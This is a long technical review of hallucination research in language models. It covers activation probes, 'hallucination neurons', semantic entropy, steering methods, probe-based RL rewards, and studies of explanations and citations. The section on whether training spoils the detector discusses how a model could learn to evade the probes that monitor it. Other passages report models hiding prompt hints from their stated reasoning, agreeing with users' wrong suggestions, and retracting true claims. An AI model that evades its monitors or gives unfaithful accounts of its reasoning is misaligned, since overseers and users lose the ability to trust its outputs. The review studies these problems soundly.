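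The labels limit how precisely anyone can measure this. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system found 81% of them but marked 16% of the unchanged details as false. The approach also has trouble with false relationships between real things, such as crediting a real book to the wrong real author, because no name in the sentence is invented.

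A probe can also check text that another model wrote. Obeso and colleagues found that this usually lowered AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04, so the probe can't depend entirely on the writing model's uncertainty. It may respond to how unfamiliar the text is to the model that processes it. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, and Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model hasn't learned enough to distinguish some of a larger model's true claims from false ones.

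They also used the probe to decide when the model should abstain. Without it, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping the answer whenever a token's score passed a cut-off raised accuracy on the remaining attempts. But they estimate that reducing hallucination meaningfully would also mean losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

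### Hallucination neurons

A probe that reads a whole layer doesn't show which neurons matter. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict whether it will hallucinate, and that changing these neurons changes its behaviour. If so, a developer could monitor or adjust only a few dozen neurons.

They put TriviaQA questions to six open models, ten times each, and for each model kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. For every neuron $j$, they measured its share in the output of its feed-forward layer while the model wrote the answer:

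$$\text{contribution}_j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the layer's whole output and $h^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$. They then trained a probe on these contributions with a penalty, $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$, that pushes most of its weights $\theta_j$ to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons, about 35 of roughly 348,000 in Gemma 3 4B.

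On new trivia questions, a probe of Gemma 3 4B's H-neurons distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, the figures were 71.0% and 56.0%. But on questions about invented things, Llama-3.1-8B's H-neurons gave 43.1% accuracy, below the 50.6% for random neurons.

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give up right answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. This behavior, which the researchers call over-compliance, is related to hallucination, but the experiment doesn't show whether switching the neurons off makes ordinary factual answers more accurate.

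Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined the claim with Gemma 3 4B and its medical relative MedGemma 4B. They trained a separate probe for each model and set of questions:

| Questions | Gemma: neurons chosen | Gemma: AUROC | MedGemma: neurons chosen | MedGemma: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 9 | 0.81 | 4 | 0.74 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 8 | 0.97 | 7 | 0.96 |
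| NQ-Open (web searches) | 4 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.61 |

So a few neurons can be used to detect many errors, although detection on web searches was weak. The biomedical score may be too high because Cavus and colleagues marked refusals as wrong answers, so the probe could have gained some of its accuracy by telling refusals from answers. They also report larger gains than the original study, but they measured AUROC above guessing, whereas the original measured the gain in accuracy over random neurons.

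The claim about location held up much less well. Of the 22 neurons that the method chose for Gemma (counting a repeat run on trivia that chose ten), 19 had a close substitute, meaning an unchosen neuron whose activity correlated with theirs at above 0.7. The method penalises the absolute size of the weights, so if two neurons behave identically, a weight of 1 on either one, or 0.5 on each, gives the same predictions and the same penalty. Tiny differences in the data or the fitting procedure can then decide which neuron the method chooses. A penalty on squared weights favours splitting the weight between them, because 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1². When Cavus and colleagues ranked neurons with that penalty instead, at most a quarter of the original choices stayed near the top.

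The selection of neurons was also unstable when repeated on resampled training data. Dividing the number of neurons that two selections shared by the number that appeared in either gave averages between 0.45 and 0.69. At the trivia average of 0.47, two sets of ten neurons would have about six in common. The trivia and biomedical selections shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce, but no neuron appeared in all three selections.

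Switching off the chosen neurons lowered accuracy slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2% for Gemma on trivia and from 48.6% to 47.7% for MedGemma on biomedicine. Both drops were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues treat them as support for a causal role. But if these neurons produced hallucinations, switching them off should have raised accuracy. Doubling their activity also lowered accuracy, to 49.0% for Gemma and 46.7% for MedGemma. Interfering with random neurons in the same layers lowered Gemma's accuracy to 48.2%, so only about one point of its drop was specific to the chosen neurons. Cavus and colleagues didn't test the models' other abilities, and they acknowledge that general damage could explain the result.

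Researchers therefore need separate evidence that a set of neurons detects errors, that the signal is located in that set, and that the set causes false answers. A set can detect errors if its activity differs between right and wrong answers, and many interchangeable sets may meet that condition. To show that the signal is located in one set, researchers have to rule out the substitutes. To show that the set causes false answers, they have to change its activity and find that errors change more than when they change random neurons. Huang similarly treats activity that predicts truth as only a candidate place to intervene.

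### Do probes work on new subjects?

A probe is much more useful if developers don't have to retrain it for every subject. In Cavus and colleagues' tests on Gemma, the probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.87 on biomedical questions and 0.72 on web searches. The probe trained on biomedical questions had an AUROC of 0.97 on that subject but only 0.63 on trivia.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on a wider range of tasks: trivia, law, financial sentiment, school science, moral judgement and finding vulnerabilities in code. H-neuron probes averaged 0.78 on the task they were trained on and 0.56 on the others. Probes transferred better between law and science, scoring about 0.7 in both directions. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. Switching the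 neurons off changed the hallucination rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which could have been chance.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the drop. Misjudging the sentiment of a financial statement is quite unlike misremembering a fact. The trivia probes did better on biomedicine, which suggests that transfer is easier between tasks that both require recall.

A high average can also hide poor detection within a subject. Vankadaru and colleagues tested probes on four sets of medical questions combined, and report AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. But the sets differed greatly in difficulty. Meditron-7B, a medical model, got more than 70% of the questions wrong on two sets of exam questions and only 5% wrong on an automatically generated set. A detector that recognised which set a question came from, and nothing else, would therefore have scored well. The published counts make it possible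 to calculate how well:

| Model | Probe, all four sets | Recognising the set only | Probe on MedMCQA exams | Probe on MedQA exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

For the first two models, the probes did barely better than a method that only recognised which set an item came from, and on the exams they did little better than guessing. The results for Llama are more convincing.

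Vankadaru and colleagues also found that, in all four models, 500 randomly chosen neurons detected errors almost as well as the best selection. This is consistent with Cavus and colleagues' finding of close substitutes, but in Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the random neurons may mostly have been identifying the type of question.

### Detectors that need only the output

Someone without access to activations can look for disagreement between a model's answers. Semantic entropy does this by meaning instead of wording. The model answers the same question several times, another model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the detector calculates

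$$-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If ten answers all give the same date, the result is 0. If five give one date, three another and two a third, it is about 1.03. "Paris" and "the French capital" count as agreement.

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with semantic entropy and with token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. These are AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B:

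| Answers | Linear probe: 8B / 70B | LoRA probe: 8B / 70B | Semantic entropy: 8B / 70B | Token entropy: 8B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.71 |
| Long medical answers | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.65 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.94 / 0.84 |
| Math solutions | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.78 / 0.69 |

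The probes have a clear advantage on long answers, including medical ones, which they didn't train on. They need long answers in their training data to do this well, as probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones. On short answers from the smaller model, token entropy did slightly better than the linear probe, and semantic entropy almost matched it.

Like self-consistency, semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats every time. A probe might catch them. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, although the wrong answers weren't necessarily the same.

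The methods also require work at different stages. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, but the model has to answer each question several times so that the answers can be compared. A linear probe adds almost no computation and leaves the answer unchanged, but someone first has to label thousands of claims. Obeso and colleagues found that labelled answers from one model can train a probe for another with little loss in performance, so the same labels can serve more than one model. Their LoRA probes can change what the model writes, but a penalty for departing from the original model kept the change very small while AUROC remained at 0.89.

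A compromise is to train a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations. The probe needs only one answer per question, but according to Obeso and colleagues it detects errors somewhat less well than semantic entropy itself. It also needs access to the activations, which providers of closed models don't normally give customers.

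## Can changing or rewarding internal activity prevent false claims?

A probe can flag a doubtful claim, but flagging it doesn't improve the answer. To do that, a developer can change the activations while the model generates text, or use the probe's scores as a reward during training.

### Steering toward the truth

The simplest form of steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

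Here $h$ is the list of activations at some layer, $v$ is a direction, and $\alpha$ sets how much of $v$ is added to $h$. One way to find $v$ is to run the model on true and false answers and subtract the average activations for the false answers from the average for the true ones. The model's weights don't change, and the addition itself takes almost no computation.

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this to attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. It trains a probe on each head and shifts the activations of only those heads whose probes best distinguish true answers from false ones. Huang reports that on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, ITI raised the share of LLaMA-7B's answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%. But the model got worse at predicting ordinary web text.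 Its average penalty per token rose from 2.16 to 2.41, which is roughly the difference between choosing among nine equally likely tokens and choosing among eleven.

Li and colleagues also found that a stronger push makes answers more truthful but less helpful, so they set $\alpha$ to balance the two. TruthfulQA counts a reply such as "I have no comment" as true, so a strong enough push can raise the truthfulness score without producing more right answers. Nguyen re-tested ITI informally and reported on a personal blog that it improved multiple-choice scores but made the model decline to answer free-form questions much more often.

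DoLa, a method from Chuang, Xie and colleagues, leaves the activations alone and changes how the model picks the next word. It reads a prediction from an early layer as well as from the final one, and favours words whose probability grew in between:

$$s(w) = \log p_{\text{final}}(w) - \log p_{\text{early}}(w)$$

DoLa favors words whose probability grows most between an early layer of a model and the final one. Suppose the model has to name the capital of Washington State. The early layer gives Seattle 40% and Olympia 5%, and the final layer gives them 50% and 40%. Seattle would normally win, but DoLa scores each word by the natural log of its final probability divided by its early one, which gives Seattle 0.22 and Olympia 2.08. DoLa considers only words that are already fairly likely in the final layer, because otherwise a word with a tiny early probability could win by accident. Huang points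 out that a word's probability can also grow because the model is becoming more confident in a mistake. On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of LLaMA-33B's answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the share that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The model also gave far fewer empty replies. If those count as abstentions, the share of attempted answers that were false fell from about 54% to 47%. But the share of all questions answered falsely rose from 37.5% to 43.6%, which is worse for a user who prefers no answer to a false one.

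### Side effects and missing controls

Steering research has grown quickly. Of the 116 works in Huang's November 2026 review, 48 concern internal states, and 29 of those date from 2026. According to the review, a higher score after steering is weak evidence on its own. As with neurons, researchers need a random comparison, here with pushes of the same size in random directions. They also need to test paraphrases, in case the direction tracks the form of the sentences instead of their truth.

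A net gain can also hide a lot of damage. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right. One edit repairs 60 wrong answers and breaks 10 right ones, while another repairs 250 and breaks 200. Both add 50 right answers, but the second breaks 40% of the answers that were already right. Huang recommends reporting the rates of repaired and broken answers separately. Some newer methods try to limit the damage by keeping the activations' overall size constant or by protecting chosen quantities. These guarantees hold only at the edited layer, and the edit can still disrupt later layers.

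*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) shows how much a random control can matter. It steered sparse autoencoder (SAE) features at three strengths on multiple-choice questions. If a feature controls an answer, stronger steering should have a larger effect. The effect grew at every step in 51.8% of 8,256 cases with the selected features, but also in 46.6% of cases with random active features.

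Developers usually discover side effects by steering first and measuring afterwards. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict them. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan measured stability, meaning how consistently a push changes the output in different contexts, and collateral spread, meaning how many other features it disturbs for a given effect on the output. For a small push along a direction $d$, the change in a later feature $j$ is roughly

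$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, g_j^\top d$$

where $g_j$ describes how sensitive that feature is to the activations. A direction that overlaps with many sensitive directions disturbs many features, much as a new fact disturbs old facts with similar keys in Kaplan and colleagues' model of memory.

Easily computed statistics, such as how crowded a feature's direction is, predicted side effects better than how often or how strongly the feature fires. Choosing features by these predictions gave results that varied by model. In GPT-2-small, the chosen features were more stable and had less collateral spread. Pythia-70M clearly improved only in stability and Llama-3.1-8B only in collateral spread, while Gemma 2 2B improved only partly. The best predictor also differed between models, so a developer would have to redo the analysis for each one. How much other features are disturbed is also only a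 proxy for what users care about, such as whether a model loses correct answers.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Steering with SAE features did worse than several simple methods on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, although the features had seemed ideal for steering because people can often tell what they represent. In each test, a model must carry out an instruction while including a given concept, such as baseball. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored highest. A judge model rates fluency, instruction following and use of the concept from 0 to 2, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero.

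Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench had used badly labelled features. They matched features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches and chose a strength for each feature separately. On several forums, the selected features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA fine-tuning had in AxBench, but prompting still worked better. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than before, perhaps because a plain tag is easier to follow, so better features probably don't explain all of steering's improvement. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

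We can't learn much about hallucination from either result, since making a model mention baseball is very different from making it tell the truth. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown names are more relevant, because turning them up or down made a model decline to answer or invent answers. In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for the same pattern in Qwen3.6-27B. The best single feature distinguished known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, which was not statistically different from an ordinary probe's 0.89. According to Che and Li's summary of Vicentino's work in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), steering one feature didn't improve calibration, and switching off several features increased hallucination.

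Che and Li then tested whether a model uses these features. They first confirmed the original effect in Gemma 2 2B, where strong steering with the "unknown" feature raised abstention on 400 questions about unfamiliar names from 33% to 79%. When they set the feature at the name itself to a value near the top of its normal range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance. Setting it there to the extreme value that steering produces raised abstention by 12 points.

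They also swapped feature values between matched questions. Let $c_0$ be a question about a known name and $c_1$ one about an unknown name, with natural feature values $Z_0$ and $Z_1$, and let $Y(c, Z)$ be the average abstention rate on question $c$ when the feature has the value $Z$. The share of the natural difference that the feature can produce is

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)}{Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)}$$

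This measure would be 1 if the feature alone made the model decline. The reverse swap gives the unknown name the known name's feature value, and measures how much of the difference disappears without the feature. Che and Li tried both swaps on the two SAE features and on dense directions, which they found by subtracting average activations. For comparison, they included a set of 147 features that a small model uses to match verbs to subjects.

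| What they swapped | Share produced | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" SAE feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| "Known" SAE feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Dense direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Dense direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Grammar features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The effects of the two SAE features were too small to distinguish from zero. The high scores for grammar show that the test can detect a feature that a model relies on. Adding Llama's dense direction nearly reproduces the behaviour, but removing it does almost nothing. Other parts of the network may carry the same information and compensate when it is removed.

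Another test measured factual accuracy instead of refusals. Asking about a game by its common name, "Battlefield Play4Free", instead of the abbreviation "BFP4F" also makes the "known" feature more active. Across 500 such pairs of questions, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying all the activations at the name from the common-name question to the abbreviation question recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the "known" feature recovered none.

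A developer who only wants the model to abstain more often might not care whether it normally uses the feature. But pushing the feature far outside its normal range can activate parts of the network that ordinary questions don't, which makes side effects harder to predict. The result also weakens the explanation that the model declines to answer because this feature marks a name as unknown.

Some results are more favourable. *Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) reports that steering along directions linked to made-up facts changed a model's behaviour with little disruption. *AudioSAE* (2026) tested steering on Whisper, a speech recogniser that sometimes transcribes speech when a recording contains none. Moderate steering of 100 features cut these false detections from 37% to 11%, while word errors on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength severely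 damaged Whisper's recognition of speech. False detections may be easier to prevent than false facts, because the right output for a recording without speech is always the same.

Steering also has to run every time someone uses the model. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead trains the effect of steering into the weights. Yang and colleagues report that CASAL also works on subjects outside the training data and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

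### Using probes as a reward

Training can also draw on activations without imitating a push. Reinforcement learning for long answers needs a score for every claim, and checking claims with a web search is slow and expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to provide the scores instead. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and they trained Google's Gemma 3 12B. Their system has four probes:

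1. A localization probe finds each checkable claim in a long answer.
2. A classification probe estimates the chance that the claim is false. If it is at least 70%, the model gets a separate prompt in which it can maintain, correct or retract the claim.
3. If the model corrects the claim, a correction probe estimates the chance that the new version is right and fixes the mistake.
4. If the model retracts the claim, a retraction probe estimates the chance that it withdrew the right thing.

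In one answer about a 1920 US court case, the model began to describe a raid on a logging operation, then added "actually, let me check that" and explained that the government had seized company records.

During RL, the model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. An unreadable response earns −0.2, and a vague one earns 0. Any other response earns the probe's estimate, but rewards for retractions are scaled down to at most 0.65 because retracting is easier than correcting. A further adjustment aims for three corrections to every two retractions, which matters because the model learned to retract first. After 60 training steps, it properly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes caught, but corrected fewer than 3% of them. After 360 steps, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

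Reading Gemma's activations worked much better than asking it to rate its own corrections. Picking the best of 256 corrections by its 1-to-10 ratings did nearly 15 points worse than picking by the probes. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own ratings made it hallucinate more. With the full system running, supervised fine-tuning on the data used for the two grading probes reduced hallucination by 39%, compared with 58% for RL, though this comparison was run only once.

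Training cost roughly $2,500, according to Goodfire's summary, *Features as Rewards*. The paper gives a higher figure, $3,818, for computing the rewards over the first 300 steps alone. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to compute the same rewards would have cost at least $344,064 by the paper's estimate, about 90 times as much.

Neither of the low figures includes the cost of making the probes. Gemini first had to check about 5 million claims twice each, in batches of ten, and grade about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the paper's price of $35 per thousand searches, with one search per request, this costs roughly $60,000. The method is still far cheaper than using Gemini throughout, but much of its cost comes from making the probes.

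### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 prompts that ask for long, factual answers, and Gemini again checked the claims. The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucination. Goodfire divides it into 10 points from changed behaviour, 35 from the effect of corrections on the text that follows, and 12.5 from corrections that resolve individual errors. The published counts show what this means for an average answer:

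| Situation | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Corrections inserted as the model writes, counting every false claim | 9.6 | 45% |
| After subtracting resolved errors and adding true claims wrongly withdrawn | 7.4 | 58% |

Only the first 10% comes from the trained model itself. The rest requires the probes to run while the model writes. The 58% reduction also involves writing 32 versions of each correction and using the best, but with one version the published counts still give a reduction of about 57%.

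The reduction is 31% if the system keeps its corrections separate instead of inserting them in the text. The model also reaches about 31% without training when the probes run and its corrections are inserted. So training accounts for a little under half of the headline figure, and the probes with inserted corrections account for the rest.

The largest component is also the hardest to explain. A correction early in an answer can stop the model from building on a mistake, and it may make the model more careful in general. The untrained model properly handled only about a fifth of the errors that the probes caught, yet inserting its poor corrections still cut later hallucination by about 25%. This suggests the interruption itself causes much of the reduction. Inserting "let me check that" at random places would be a useful control, but Prasad and colleagues don't report one.

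The reduction in false claims doesn't seem to come from the model saying less. The average number of claims per answer fell from 63.6 to 59.1, but false claims fell by more, so the number not marked false rose from about 46 to 49.5. (This number includes some claims that Gemini could not classify as true or false.) Scores changed by no more than a point on nine of ten general benchmarks and fell from 69.2% to 67.2% on the tenth, MMLU.

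The probes still miss about 44 of every 100 false claims. Of the 56 or so they catch, the model properly corrects 12, retracts 20 and mishandles 24. Even when the model succeeds, the false claim stays in the answer with a correction after it, so the answer is more accurate but may not be pleasant to read. About 3% of answers go badly wrong. In the court case above, the model later retracted its claim to know the case, then kept discussing it and taking back what it had said.

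Training also taught the model to abandon true claims when the probes flag them. About 15% of the claims the probes flag are true. Before training, the model maintained roughly 30% to 45% of these, but afterwards it maintained almost none, because maintaining a claim earned no reward. As a result, it wrongly corrects or retracts about one true claim per answer. Rewarding the model for defending true claims might fix this.

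### Does training spoil the detector?

Many safety researchers warn against training a model on the signals that people use to monitor it. The model can raise its score by becoming more accurate, but it can also learn to make errors that the detector doesn't recognise. Either way, the developer would see fewer warnings and have no way to tell which had happened. With hallucination, a model might change its activations so that false claims look true to the probes, or learn phrasings that the probes overrate.

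During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processes the student's text. This is meant to block the first route, because the student gains nothing by changing its own activations unless its text changes too. The student can still learn to write text that misleads the copy.

Prasad and colleagues offer evidence that this didn't happen. Gemini's grades, which played no part in the RL rewards, improved along with the probes' scores. The share of caught errors that the model properly corrected or retracted rose from 17% to 52%. The grading probes also picked equally good corrections whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model. Goodfire concludes that the model can change its behaviour far more easily than its representations. The published counts for the detector also support this, since it caught about 62% of false claims before training and 61%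 after.

That result is encouraging, but the test put fairly little pressure on the detector. The rewards applied to the corrections, and nothing in training rewarded the model for getting a false claim past the classification probe. Penalising every flagged claim directly would put much more pressure on the detector. Gemini also supplied the labels used to train the probes, so a mistake shared by Gemini and the probes would look like success, although the researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand. Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that the model might learn to evade the probes with further optimization. Using a separate detector only for testing would make such evasion easier to notice.

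## Do explanations help people catch false claims?

Probes and sparse autoencoders are tools for developers. Chatbot users see other kinds of explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the answer, links to sources, and reasons written by the model. Showing these explanations doesn't change the answer, so it prevents harm only if the user notices that a claim is false and rejects it.

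Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, make a stronger case for explanation. In their survey, they argue that insufficient explainability is a major contributor to hallucination, because it limits people's ability to trace errors and validate what a model writes. They divide methods into internal ones, which examine the model's workings, and post-hoc ones, which interpret or check its output. The post-hoc group is very broad, and even includes searches that take place before the model answers. Sorting some of the methods by their effect on errors is more informative:

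| Method | Group in the survey | Effect on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Word scores, such as SHAP | Internal | May expose them |
| Attention maps | Internal | May expose them |
| FreshPrompt, which adds current search results to the prompt | Post-hoc, before the answer | Can prevent them |
| EVER, which checks and revises text as the model writes | Post-hoc, during the answer | Can correct them |
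| RARR, which finds evidence and edits the finished text | Post-hoc, after the answer | Can correct them |

The methods that reduce errors do so by supplying facts, checking claims or editing text. They may also leave a readable record, but the record doesn't remove the error. Deng and colleagues give no effect sizes, and they acknowledge that factual errors don't always stem from poor explainability. If a model never learned a person's birthday, letting people trace every step of its guess would not supply the correct date.

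Methods that expose errors without correcting them help only if the explanation accurately describes how the model produced the answer, and if readers understand it and act on it.

### Scores for each word

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. With a language model, SHAP can treat the words of the prompt as the team members and the probability of the answer as the winnings.

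Suppose a model reads "Capital of Australia" and gives a 60% probability to Sydney, which is wrong. Removing words changes that probability. In this invented example, it is 0% with no words or only "of", 6% with "capital" or "capital of", 30% with "Australia" or "of Australia", and 54% with "capital Australia". To share out the 60 points, add the words one at a time and credit each with the change it causes. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all six orders:

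| Order of adding words | "capital" | "of" | "Australia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital, of, Australia | 6 | 0 | 54 |
| capital, Australia, of | 6 | 6 | 48 |
| of, capital, Australia | 6 | 0 | 54 |
| of, Australia, capital | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Australia, capital, of | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Australia, of, capital | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Average** | **17** | **2** | **41** |

For a prompt with a set $N$ of $n$ words, the score of word $i$ is

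$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the probability of the answer when the model sees only the words in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$.

An exact calculation needs $v$ for every combination of words. Adding a word doubles the number of combinations, because each existing one can occur with or without it. Three words have 8 combinations, 20 words have about a million, and 100 words have about $10^{30}$. SHAP therefore estimates the scores for long inputs from a sample of combinations. LIME, a similar tool from 2016, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Both tools can feed the model fragments that nobody would write, and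 Deng and colleagues warn that methods of this kind can be unreliable on nonsensical inputs.

Even exact scores wouldn't show that the answer "Sydney" is wrong. A model that correctly answered "Canberra" would probably also rely mostly on "Australia" and "capital", so the user would see much the same highlighting. Word scores should be more useful when the error comes from the prompt, for example when an outdated passage has the most influence on the answer.

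Attention maps take less computation because the model computes attention weights anyway. They show how much each position in the text drew on each word, but they leave out the feed-forward layers, which seem to hold many of the stored facts. An attention map of Zucchet and colleagues' small model would have looked almost the same before and after the model forgot its original biographies.

There is little evidence that such displays help people. The closest test covered here used images. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave visual puzzles to 100 people, most of whom also saw answers from an AI system that was right 60% of the time. Adding a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI did not help significantly more than showing its answer alone. With only 20 people in each group, the study could have missed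 a modest benefit.

### Does a model give its real reasons?

Written reasons are easier to follow, and many people take them at face value. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine treated its justifications as an at least partly accurate account of how it had reached its answers.

Research from 2023 cast doubt on whether a model's stated reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the reasoning's influence on the final answer varied greatly between tasks.

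Later studies turned the cue test into a measure of explanation faithfulness. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily more faithful.

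*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews this earlier work and runs the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The rate averaged 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with users. A user who suggests a wrong answer may therefore get back what looks like an independent argument for it.

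Users also often can't see these admissions. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers, and many commercial products show users only a summary of the reasoning. All these rates depend on how the responses are scored, though. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

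An explanation that describes how a model works should help people predict what the model will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions before and after reading its explanations. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

An explanation can be readable without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people DeepSeek-R1's solutions to hard science and mathematics problems. Some people also saw the reasoning that R1 wrote before answering, and found it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases. Others saw a justification that a different model wrote afterwards, and found it helpful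 in 83% of cases, although it could not have influenced R1's answer.

A faithful explanation, one that accurately describes how the model reached its answer, wouldn't guarantee that the answer is true either. It would at least show when the model had guessed, but if the model has learned a myth, a faithful explanation can give that myth as the reason for a false answer.

### Do cited pages support the claims?

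A citation only has to lead to a page that supports the claim, which the user can check without knowing how the model produced the claim.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then compared the claims with the pages cited for them. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A user who opens a link and sees a page on the right subject could easily assume that it supports the claim.

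The share of supported claims fell as models were allowed to search more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources.

These figures measure whether the cited pages support the claims, so an unsupported claim may still be true. They may also somewhat understate how often the pages support the claims, because a citation at the end of a passage counted for all the uncited sentences before it, even though it may not have applied to all of them. The language model that graded the claims also marked any uncertain case as unsupported.

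Other measurements of citation accuracy vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that three AI search engines had citation accuracy of 40–68%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which research agents scored 78–94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. A single accuracy figure for AI citations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

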